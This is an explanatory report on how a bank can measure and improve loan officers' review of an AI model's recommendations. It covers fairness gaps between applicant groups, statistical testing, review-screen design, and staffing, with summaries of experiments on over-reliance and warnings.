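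Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, evaluated their company's AI, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment. They rejected equal approval rates as the test of fairness because medical guidelines legitimately differ by age and sex, and compared error rates instead. Kaya and Bogers compared selection rates only among qualified candidates. They also mention an American rule of thumb that treats a ratio between groups' rates below 80 per cent as unacceptable, but warn that it may not suit the EU.

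Conclusions about group differences can depend on the measure used, even within a single trial. In the Dane County bail trial, Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the risk scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which widened an existing gender difference in decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted wrong decisions and found no significant change for either gender. Both findings can be true, because a judge can become more lenient or stricter without a significant change in the number of wrong decisions.

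### The 1,000 cases, group by group

Suppose 800 of the bank's applicants were born in the country (group A) and 200 were born abroad (group B). The percentages in the middle two rows are the catch rate and the false override rate.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors | 48 (6%) | 32 (16%) | 80 (8%) |
| Errors officers caught | 24 (50%) | 8 (25%) | 32 (40%) |
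| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 (2.7%) | 8 (4.8%) | 28 (3.0%) |
| Final errors | 44 (5.5%) | 32 (16%) | 76 (7.6%) |

Review lowers the overall error rate from 8 to 7.6 per cent, but only group A benefits. In group B, the officers introduce as many errors as they remove. The gap between the groups therefore grows from 10 to 10.5 percentage points.

It is tempting to blame the model for 10 of those points and the officers for half a point. That understates the officers' part, because they could have narrowed the gap they started with. A group's final error rate depends on the model's error rate (e), the catch rate (c) and the false override rate (f):

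final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The bank can put group A's figures into group B's formula, one part at a time. If the officers had reviewed group B as well as they reviewed group A, group B's final error rate would have been 10.2 per cent and the gap 4.7 points. If the model had been as accurate for group B as for group A, with the officers' review unchanged, the rate would have been 9 per cent and the gap 3.5 points.

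Better review would therefore close 5.8 points of the gap, and a better model would close 7.0. These add up to more than the 10.5-point gap because a missed error requires both a wrong recommendation and an officer who accepts it, so preventing either one prevents the miss. The bank should report both figures instead of scaling them to add up to 100 per cent.

The total also mixes wrong refusals with wrong grants. Suppose the wrong refusals divide like this:

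| Wrong refusals | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 (3.3%) | 24 (12%) | 8.8 points | 3.7 |
| After review | 10 (1.3%) | 18 (9%) | 7.8 points | 7.2 |

Review has narrowed the gap in wrongful refusal rates by one percentage point, but applicants born abroad are now seven times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly refused, up from less than four times. A bank that had not decided beforehand whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio could pick whichever made its officers look better.

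### How much 32 errors can show

The catch rate of 25 per cent for group B is based on only 32 wrong recommendations. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 42 per cent, which overlaps with group A's interval of about 36 to 64 per cent.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are the same, so the bank should calculate an interval for the difference between them. The difference is 25 points, with an interval from about 3 to 43. Officers probably catch fewer errors about group B, but the gap could be very small or very large. If a few officers reviewed most of group B's files, the uncertainty is greater than the interval shows, because one careless officer could account for many of the misses.

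The half-point increase in the overall gap is much less certain, because its interval runs from a narrowing of 3.7 points to a widening of 4.7. The officers did widen the gap in these 1,000 cases, but the bank can't conclude that they usually do.

To measure group B's catch rate to within five percentage points, the bank would need about 290 wrong recommendations about that group, which would take about 1,800 of the group's files.

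Small numbers can also make a remedy appear to work. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole in invented cases. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with simulated AI advice, and 32 with advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, ignoring which group came off worse. The average gap fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 and then 11.1, and they concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

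But a person who judges only four candidates from each group will often do better with one group by luck. Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in every condition. If they had been equally accurate for both groups, chance alone would have produced average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, shrinking because the number of cases doubled each time. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort their results. Even so, the observed gaps were close to those expected from chance, so they are very weak evidence that the charts helped.

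A bank can avoid this problem by giving officers the same number of files in every condition. It can also randomly shuffle the group labels many times, recalculating the gap each time, to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

### Whether advice works differently for each group

The split table compares the model before and after review, so it can't show what the recommendations do to officers' decisions. A randomised trial can. Suppose one gives these error rates from 1,000 files with recommendations and 1,000 without:

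| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without recommendations | 16% | 21% | 5 points |
| With recommendations | 5.5% | 16% | 10.5 points |
| Effect of recommendations | −10.5 points | −5 points | +5.5 points |

Recommendations help both groups, but they help group A more. Statisticians test the difference with an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of one thing depends on another:

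error rate = b₀ + b₁ × advice + b₂ × group B + b₃ × (advice × group B)

"Advice" is 1 if the officer saw a recommendation and 0 otherwise, and "group B" is 1 for applicants in that group and 0 for others. Here b₀ is 16, b₁ is −10.5, b₂ is 5 and b₃, the interaction, is 5.5. Almog used a regression of this form to compare groups of people who received AI advice, whereas the bank would compare groups of applicants.

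Testing each group separately is a common mistake. The effect is clearly different from zero for group A but not for group B, because group B has a quarter as many files. Separate tests might therefore lead someone to conclude that recommendations help only group A. The right test is on the interaction, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −2.7 to +13.7 points. The trial is compatible with recommendations slightly narrowing the gap or severely widening it.

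### Files that differ only in the group

Real applicants from two groups differ in many ways besides the group, such as how long they have had a bank account. Matched cases remove these differences. The bank copies the decorator's file, changes the name and place of birth on the copy, and gives each officer one version at random. If the recommendation is "refuse" on both versions and officers override it less often for the applicant born abroad, they are treating applicants differently by group.

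To test the officers alone, the bank must keep the model's recommendation the same on both copies. If the recommendation can change, the test measures the officers and the model together. No officer should see both copies, because they might recognise the pair and realise it is a test. The bank also has to change every page that reveals the group, including letters and photographs.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, points out that a person's name may suggest their social class, region or when their family immigrated, as well as their group. An officer who reacts to a name may be reacting to any of these, so the bank should use several names for each group.

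Testing a model this way takes little effort. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 pairs of applications that differed by race through each of 14 language models. At ninety seconds per file, a loan officer would need about 1,200 hours to review both applications in every pair. Audits therefore often cover only the AI. Worledge and colleagues, for example, swapped the names in 155 court cases and found that their assistant's accuracy was equivalent across race and gender to within two percentage points. That result doesn't show how the students who used the assistant treated different debtors.

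Matched cases also miss causes that lie in the files. If officers treat the two copies alike but still catch fewer errors in group B's real applications, the cause is more likely to be foreign payslips or short credit histories than the officers' attitudes.

### Showing that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap unless the data show otherwise, so a bank can "pass" by testing too few people. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that the opposite happens with very large datasets, where a gap too small to matter counts as significant.

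An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as a margin chosen beforehand, and the bank has to provide evidence that it is smaller. In the standard version, the bank tests separately whether the gap is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for the 5 per cent level, under which the bank passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

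Suppose the bank decides that review must not change the gap in final errors by more than two points in either direction. The estimated change is 0.5 points, but its 90 per cent interval runs from −3.1 to +4.1, so the bank has not shown whether the change is within that limit or beyond it. If review really made no difference to the gap, the bank would need about 10,000 files in the same mix to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the change is within the limit.

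Taking slightly more than half the files from group B would reduce this to about 5,700. But the model is wrong more often about group B, so the share of wrong recommendations would rise from 8 to about 11.5 per cent, which could make officers unusually alert.

Selvaraj and colleagues used a margin of five points for their insurance AI. Across 7,166 cases, the differences in error rate by sex, age and socioeconomic status fell well inside that margin. They knew the patient's race in only 920 cases. When they adjusted for the type of treatment and other characteristics, the intervals for race extended slightly beyond the margin, so they rightly called that result inconclusive.

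Their margin was generous, however. The AI made errors in about 6 per cent of cases, so the error rate could have been 6 per cent for one group and almost 11 per cent for another without breaching the margin. The bank should set its own margin by deciding how many people it is willing to see harmed. A margin of two percentage points would allow 20 extra wrong decisions for every 1,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group.

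The burden of proof can also depend on how the result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying that a gap exceeds the tolerated level, which puts avoiding false accusations first, from screening, which puts catching violations first. A regulator about to fine the bank would want certification, but screening would suit the bank's own analyst, who only has to decide where to look next.

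### People who belong to more than one group

Comparing women with men, and then applicants born abroad with those born in the country, can miss a problem that affects only one combination. Suppose four equally large groups have these final error rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 2% | 8% |
| Born abroad | 8% | 2% |

Women and men both average 5 per cent, and so do people born in the country and people born abroad. The difference appears only when the results are broken down by both characteristics at once.

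Testing combinations of characteristics makes each sample smaller. If women make up half of group B and the officers catch 4 of the 16 errors about them, the interval for the catch rate runs from about 10 to 50 per cent. The bank can choose a few combinations where it has reason to expect harm, and use matched cases for the rest. *HALF* (2025), which tests language models on hiring, produced six versions of each résumé by combining two genders with three ethnicities, plus a neutral version. The bank could use the same method with its officers to give every combination an equal number of files.

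### Missing group data and biased answers

The bank may not know which group an applicant belongs to. Some organisations infer it, for example from names. At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, about 41 per cent of the CVs stated the person's gender. Kaya and Bogers inferred it for another 36 per cent and could not determine it for the rest.

Mistakes in these guesses tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. If the bank randomly put one in ten applicants from each group in the wrong group, the measured final error rates would be 5.8 per cent for group A and 12.8 per cent for group B. The gap would appear to be 7 percentage points instead of 10.5.

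EU law adds a further obstacle for ethnicity, religion and health, which are specially protected categories under the GDPR. Gender and age are covered only by its ordinary rules. The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems process the protected categories to detect and correct bias, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which allows such processing on an exceptional basis, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the extended permission among the changes for both developers and deployers, and notes that the processing must be strictly necessary. A bank could therefore have trouble justifying a permanent ethnicity file if a limited sample would do. Matched cases with invented applicants avoid much of the problem because they reveal nobody's real ethnicity.

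Biased answer keys are harder to detect. Suppose the experts who set the right answers are as biased against foreign payslips as the model and the officers are, and wrongly endorse ten refusals in group B. The test then shows 32 model errors for this group when the true number is 42. The officers' true catch rate is 19 per cent, not the measured 25, and the true final error rate is 21 per cent, not 16. A larger test with the same experts would repeat the mistake and make the results look more precise. The bank needs assessors who can read the documents and, where possible, don't see the applicant's group.

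### Matching the remedy to the cause

The results point to different remedies, though several causes may be present together.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes more errors about group B, and officers catch the same share in both groups | The model | Have the developer retrain it, or stop using it for the affected applications |
| Officers catch fewer errors about group B, but treat matched files alike | Information missing from the files or hard to read | Translate documents, or send these files to officers who know them |
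| Officers treat matched files differently only when they see a recommendation | Selective adherence | Withhold recommendations on these files until a new procedure passes the test |
| Officers treat matched files differently even without recommendations | The officers' own preferences or the bank's rules | Clarify the lending rules and have a second officer decide separately |
| The interval includes both harmless and serious gaps | Unknown | Collect more cases before claiming that review is fair |

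In the bank's example, both the model and the officers need attention. The officers' ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones (d′) is about 1.9 for group A but only 1.0 for group B. Their criteria, or how much evidence they require before overriding, are fairly similar (0.97 and 1.17). The officers' difficulty with group B therefore seems to come more from a lack of information than from reluctance to override.

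Urging officers to override more often in group B could therefore equalise the catch rates but still harm the group. If officers caught 50 per cent of the errors in group B, as they do in group A, they would also overturn about 27 correct recommendations, and group B's final error rate would rise from 16 to about 21 per cent.

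## Designing the review screen and the order of steps

Changing what the screen shows and when can change how a bank's officers review loans, without retraining the model. Suppose the recommendation to refuse and the score of 38 appear as soon as the officer opens the decorator's file. The screen gives no reasons, the hospital letter is in another system, and an override takes twenty minutes of paperwork. The bank could delay the recommendation, explain it, attach a warning to it or leave it out. None of these changes helps in every setting, and some slow the officers down.

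### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing steps are designed to make reviewers think before they accept a recommendation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor might have to work through a checklist, or name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one.

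In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions. They suspected that people rarely study an AI's explanations and instead form a general impression of how competent it is. Forcing was meant to make people look at each case.

The 199 participants, recruited online, saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap, identifying the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, as if it had missed the rice on a plate of curry.

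Two simple designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs held the suggestion back: one until people had made their own choice, which they could then revise, one for 30 seconds, and one until people clicked a button to see it. The table gives the percentage of meals for which people found the right ingredient to remove.

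| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI at all still did much better on those meals. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The AI was wrong on three meals in every twelve, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other nine from about 72 to 67 per cent. People seem to have rejected more of the AI's suggestions, both good and bad.

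Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the design more, so if a bank lets officers vote on the screen, they may choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2 to 11 per cent among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved clearly at the easier task of finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively.

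Forcing failed in an experiment cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Officers in a hurry can also defeat the step by clicking any answer to bring up the recommendation, which would show up as very short times for the first answer.

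### Delays and advice on request

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Each person used only two designs and saw three wrong suggestions in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The designs do, however, have quite different drawbacks.

A 30-second delay would take a third of the 90 seconds a loan officer has for each file. Over 1,000 files, it would add more than eight hours of waiting if officers did nothing else in the meantime. The delay helps only if officers spend it reading the bank statements.

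Showing the model's advice only on request takes no time when the officer doesn't want it. But an officer who never asks loses the model's help, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot users showed that asking isn't a sign of careful thought. Having officers record their own judgement before they see the advice usually takes a few seconds longer than letting them accept it immediately, but it gives the bank the initial answers it needs to measure how much they rely on the advice.

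### Physicians and a failing heart-sound AI

The most recent test of judging first, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, had a discouraging result. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and 0 (summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*).

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve its performance. In the final block, that group was right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

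If a reliability of 0 per cent means that every recommendation in the final block was wrong, then every correct answer there was an override, and the physicians caught 58 per cent of the errors, a substantial share. It is more worrying that most of them did not report that the whole system had broken down.

The result conflicts less with Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment than it appears to. Forcing did not raise overall accuracy in either study. In the meal experiment it helped only when the AI was wrong, and people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately did so badly in those cases that almost any change could have helped.

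The quality of the first judgement may explain much of the remaining difference. Most people can see rice on a plate, but classifying a heart sound takes training. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final block, so physicians may often have committed to a wrong first answer, which gives no protection.

The physicians also had an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time at first, which gave them good reason to trust it before it failed, whereas the meal AI was right 75 per cent of the time throughout. The gap of 13 points may be partly due to chance. If the two groups were the same size, each had only 24 physicians, so a few weak performers could have lowered the average. More than a third of the participants were still in training.

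Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, which would take an experiment that varies the difficulty of the task and the AI's reliability separately. Until then, a bank has most reason to use forcing on files where officers can form a sound opinion of their own. The decorator's file is one of these, provided the officer can see the letter.

### When explanations help people check

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, or it can make the recommendation look well founded without helping. The effect depends largely on how much work checking takes. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task unaided.

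The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for court files met this condition because each answer linked to the lines that supported it. The phrase "insufficient capacity to repay" does not meet it, because the officer would have to assess the whole application again to check the phrase, which takes longer than believing it.

Many explanation tools list how much each fact raised or lowered the score. For the decorator, the list might show that three months without income took off 22 points and four years of steady trade added 6. Even if the list describes the model accurately, it won't reveal the error, because the missing fact is in the hospital letter, which the model never processed.

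Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how such lists might also persuade people. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. About half of them also saw how each feature of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

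On average, people gave up a right answer for a wrong one about once in the 12 cars, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. A questionnaire afterwards asked how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People who found it more transparent tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and both of these opinions went with more switches to wrong answers. After the analysis had allowed for these opinions, transparency itself went with fewer:

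- direct link between transparency and switches to wrong answers: −0.26
- indirect link through trust in the AI's competence: +0.21
- indirect link through responsibility: +0.22
- total: +0.17

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people examine an AI's recommendation but also make the AI seem competent and accountable, so people become less vigilant.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, and these did make the AI seem more transparent. They did not assign trust or responsibility at random, so people may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it. The explanations correlated only weakly with switches to wrong answers (0.105), which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The study therefore gives a bank a reason to test whether its explanations persuade reviewers,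 but it doesn't show that removing them would improve decisions.

Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards but did not test them. Designers could show on the screen where an explanation may be imprecise, and keep the explanation visually separate from anything that looks like approval. They could also ask people to justify changing their first judgement to match the AI's.

### Displaying uncertainty

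A confidence figure is meant to show the officer which files are most likely to contain an error. It can do this only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, the model is right in about 70 per cent of the cases it marks as 70 per cent certain.

In the meal experiment, the design that displayed the AI's confidence did not differ significantly on any measure from the one with explanations alone. People using these two designs found the right ingredient in only 8 per cent of the meals the AI got wrong. The experiment tested one form of confidence display in one task, so it does not rule out better ones.

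A more basic problem with confidence scores is that the model calculates them only from the data it has. It can give a score of 95 per cent based on the decorator's bank statements when it has no data about his illness. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* describes a related problem in software that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. On noisy or unusual images, the models tended to produce normal-looking values whatever the patient's true condition, so they could miss people with weak hearts.

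The bank should therefore check calibration separately for files that contain documents the model does not use. If the model's average confidence on 100 such files is 92 per cent but it is right on only 80, showing that confidence would discourage officers from checking the files where they could do the most good. It would be better to show no confidence figure on those files.

### Warning reviewers about errors

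A warning is easy to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with 616 participants in total. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI advised them on the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of one type, in which the two colours were fairly evenly balanced. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

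The table gives the percentage of errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13 | 7 |
| Told that 80% are correct | 20 | 13 |
| Told neither | 29 | 19 |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
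| General warning about errors and bias | 17 | 14 |
| No warning | 30 | 28 |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| General warning | 32 | 15 |
| No warning | 35 | 24 |
| General warning, but never had the AI | 4 | 6 |

The second column matters because people had started to repeat the AI's mistake even when they worked without it. An officer who works with a biased model for months might similarly go on refusing the same kinds of applicants after the bank stops using it.

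Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In the first experiment, average results were better with the error rate, but the two wordings did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between people told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and people told neither figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's advice.

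The general warning worked in the second experiment but largely failed in the third, which repeated the second. While the AI was on, warned and unwarned people made about the same number of errors. After it was turned off, the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the bias people had acquired. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this evidence is weaker than that from the second experiment.

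The third experiment shows the harm from the AI more clearly. Across all 60 samples, people who had its advice made errors on about 6 per cent, whether or not they had been warned, and people without it made errors on about 3 per cent. The task was easy and the AI was worse at it than the participants, which is the reverse of the bank's situation. Still, warned people followed wrong advice that they were able to recognise as wrong. More than 80 per cent of both groups noticed that the AI made errors, and their estimates of how often were close to the true rate. They seem to have lacked a reason to doubt its advice on the particular sample in front of them.

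#### Warnings about error and responsibility in hiring

*Check the box!* (2023) tested whether warnings make people check more. The 93 participants, nearly all students, acted as recruiters and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the degree title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

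One group read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. For the first job, its members opened 15 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second job, they spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Another group read that the GDPR made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They did not check significantly more than the control group.

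Neither message led to better choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. But the people warned about errors worked harder and rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, at 4.3 against 3.7 out of 5.

People who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better, but that may be because careful people do both. A warning about where the system fails, for example on unfamiliar degree titles, might have worked better.

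### Showing evidence without a verdict

The bank could remove the recommendation and use the model only to organise the evidence. The screen would chart the decorator's monthly income and mark the three empty months, without showing a score. Officers could not over-rely on a recommendation because they would not see one.

Reviewers who never saw the model's recommendation would also lose its help when it is right. In the bank's test, officers' first answers were right 83 per cent of the time and the model's 92 per cent, so a bank that hid every recommendation might make nine more errors in each 100 files. In Benk and Miller's experiment, withholding the recommendation did not improve overall accuracy.

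Splitting the AI's verdict into parts doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. In *Check the box!*, half of the people saw a single percentage for each applicant and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, but both groups chose equally good applicants. In another experiment, which *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and a complete solution reduced that reliance further.

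Showing only some of the evidence can also steer an officer. A chart that marks the empty months in red and leaves out the letter in effect recommends refusal. Letting reviewers change the model's assumptions is more promising. *AI Watchdog* reports that people were better able to check an AI's data analysis when the AI divided the work into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. On a loan screen, the officer might mark the three months as sick leave and see the score rise from 38 to 61 when they are excluded, which would show how much of the refusal depended on the gap.

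### Sending only some cases to people

Officers who must review every file can give less attention to each one. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists in four workshops checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses. Some also favoured tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a good reason not to let reviewers pick their own cases.

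Software can make the selection instead. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* presents a method that withholds the model's estimates for heart scans where they are likely to be unreliable. The remaining estimates were more accurate. This shows that software can find some of a model's errors in advance, but not that doctors would judge the withheld scans correctly.

Suppose the bank's software flags 200 of the 1,000 files, and these contain 50 of the model's 80 errors. Officers review only the flagged files and have the same total working time as before. Assume for now that their catch rate and false override rate also stay the same.

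| | Officers review all 1,000 files | Officers review 200 flagged files |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | 90 seconds | 7½ minutes |
| Model's errors among these files | 80 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 32 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 28 | 5 |
| Final errors in all 1,000 files | 76 | 65 |

The officers catch fewer errors, but the bank makes fewer wrong decisions because the officers see far fewer correct recommendations that they could wrongly overturn. If the extra time raised their catch rate to 60 per cent, the number of wrong decisions would fall to 55. But the flagged files may be harder, and officers who expect trouble may overturn more of the correct recommendations. If they overturned 10 per cent of them instead of 3, and their catch rate stayed at its original level, the bank would make 75 wrong decisions, almost the same number as when the officers reviewed every file.

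Nobody would see the other 30 errors. Applicants the model refuses without review would also have received a solely automated decision, with the legal consequences that follow. The bank could avoid this by letting the model approve loans alone while officers review every refusal, but it would then have to accept the model's wrong approvals.

To learn what the flag misses, the bank should also have experts examine a random sample of the unflagged files, where they would expect to find nearly four errors per hundred. It should also compare how well the flag works for different groups of applicants. A flag based on the model's own confidence will probably miss the decorator's file.

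### Redesigning one loan screen

The bank's present screen has one fault that no forcing step or warning can repair, which is that the letter isn't on it. The redesign therefore starts with the evidence. When the officer opens the decorator's file, the new screen works as follows:

1. The bank statements and the hospital letter appear side by side, with a notice that the model has not processed the letter. The score stays hidden.
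2. The officer records "grant", "smaller loan" or "refuse".
3. The recommendation appears with its two or three main reasons, and each reason links to the lines in the file that support it.
4. The officer can mark the income gap as explained and see the score without it.
5. The officer makes the final decision. If the first judgement and the recommendation differ, the officer names the document that settled the matter, whichever way the decision goes.

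Only files with documents that the model ignores go through step 2. The bank must not use the model's recommendation to decide which files get this step. If the step appeared only when the model recommended refusal, officers would soon learn to take a request for their judgement as a sign to refuse.

Step 5 replaces the twenty minutes of paperwork. It requires as much work from an officer who gives in to the model as from one who overrides it.

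| Change | What it should improve | How the bank can test it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and notice on the screen | Catch rate on files with letters | Show the notice on a random half of these files | Officers check less when there is no notice |
| First judgement | Catch rate on errors that officers can recognise unaided | Require it from a random half of the officers | Officers enter anything to see the score |
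| Linked reasons | Time needed to check a reason, and sensitivity (d′) | In past files, include some reasons that the linked lines contradict | Officers read only the linked lines |
| Score without the gap | Catch rate where a document explains the gap | Compare officers' changes with experts' | Officers explain away real problems, as with the shopkeeper |
| Same short reason for either decision | Share of noticed errors that officers actually override | Compare the two forms on past files, then ask officers which errors they had noticed | Careless overrides become easier |

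If the bank introduced all five changes together and the catch rate rose, it would not know which to keep. The letter should go on the screen in any case, because officers can't weigh a document they don't have. The first judgement and the linked reasons take more time, from officers and the developer respectively. The bank can test both at once by dividing officers at random among four screens that include neither change, only the first judgement, only the linked reasons, or both.

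Suppose officers catch 40 per cent of the errors in files with letters, and the bank wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. Each side of a comparison then needs about 97 wrong recommendations. If the model is wrong in one in five of these files, the bank needs about 970 files in total, which is enough for both comparisons because every file counts towards each. It would need more files to allow for differences between officers, and more again to find out whether the two changes work better together.

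The files should stay mixed into the ordinary queue. If one file in ten contains a letter, the whole test takes about 9,700 files, which is about six hours of work for each of 40 officers at their normal pace.

The bank must also count false overrides, because overturning an extra 5 per cent of the correct recommendations in these files would cancel the gain from the higher catch rate. If linked reasons alone produce the improvement, the bank can drop the first judgement and save officers time. If the first judgement helps only officers who also have the links, it probably works by making them read the evidence, and the bank should keep both.

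## Staffing and monitoring review after deployment

A bank can test its loan model, redesign the officers' screen and still have poor review a year later if applications have increased, trained officers have left or the developer has updated the model. Officers need time and support every day, and the bank has to keep measuring how many errors they catch.

### How many reviewers the work takes

Suppose the trial showed that officers need three minutes per file instead of ninety seconds. The bank receives 500 applications a day, so review takes 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. An officer has about six hours a day for review after breaks, meetings and training, so the bank needs five reviewers (25 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.2). At ninety seconds per file it would need only three, so managers may be tempted to keep the shorter time.

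Those five have to be at work every day. If one is ill, the other four have 24 hours between them, so they must either rush or leave 20 files unfinished. If officers are away on 15 per cent of working days, the bank has to employ six to have five present on an average day.

A busy Monday with 700 applications requires 35 hours of review, which is six people's work. The bank should decide beforehand that the extra files can wait until Tuesday. Otherwise, officers may check files less carefully to get through them all. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. He also reports that in his own research, people who had come to rely on a system became worse at noticing even its obvious errors.

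*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends enforced breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes work, and rotation between tasks with and without AI. It is a position paper that bases these proposals on earlier research and does not test them.

### Authority, training, feedback and escalation

An officer with enough time may still accept a wrong refusal if overriding it could cost them a bonus. The bank should put in writing that officers may depart from the model, and that an override with a stated reason will not count against them if it later proves wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not profit from accepting the AI's output. An officer who earns commission on every loan has a reason to accept every "grant".

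Training should use the model's known failures. Officers can practise on past files in which the model ignored a medical letter or misread foreign payslips, mixed with files it judged correctly, and learn the right answer after each one. The bank needs to update this training whenever the developer changes the model, because the new version may make different mistakes.

Officers also need to know how their decisions turned out. Repayment provides feedback slowly, and refused applicants provide none, so most feedback has to come from audits. Each month the bank could show every officer some errors they missed and some correct recommendations they overturned, along with the evidence that settled each case. If it showed only the missed errors, officers would probably learn to override more often, whether or not the model was wrong.

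Officers should be able to pass a difficult file to a senior colleague without falling behind on a target. They also need a separate way to report repeated errors. An officer who sees the model ignore a third medical letter in a week should report it to someone who can switch off recommendations for such files. The bank should also ask officers regularly whether the model seems to be getting worse. More of the physicians using the failing heart-sound AI reported the problem when asked than reported it unprompted.

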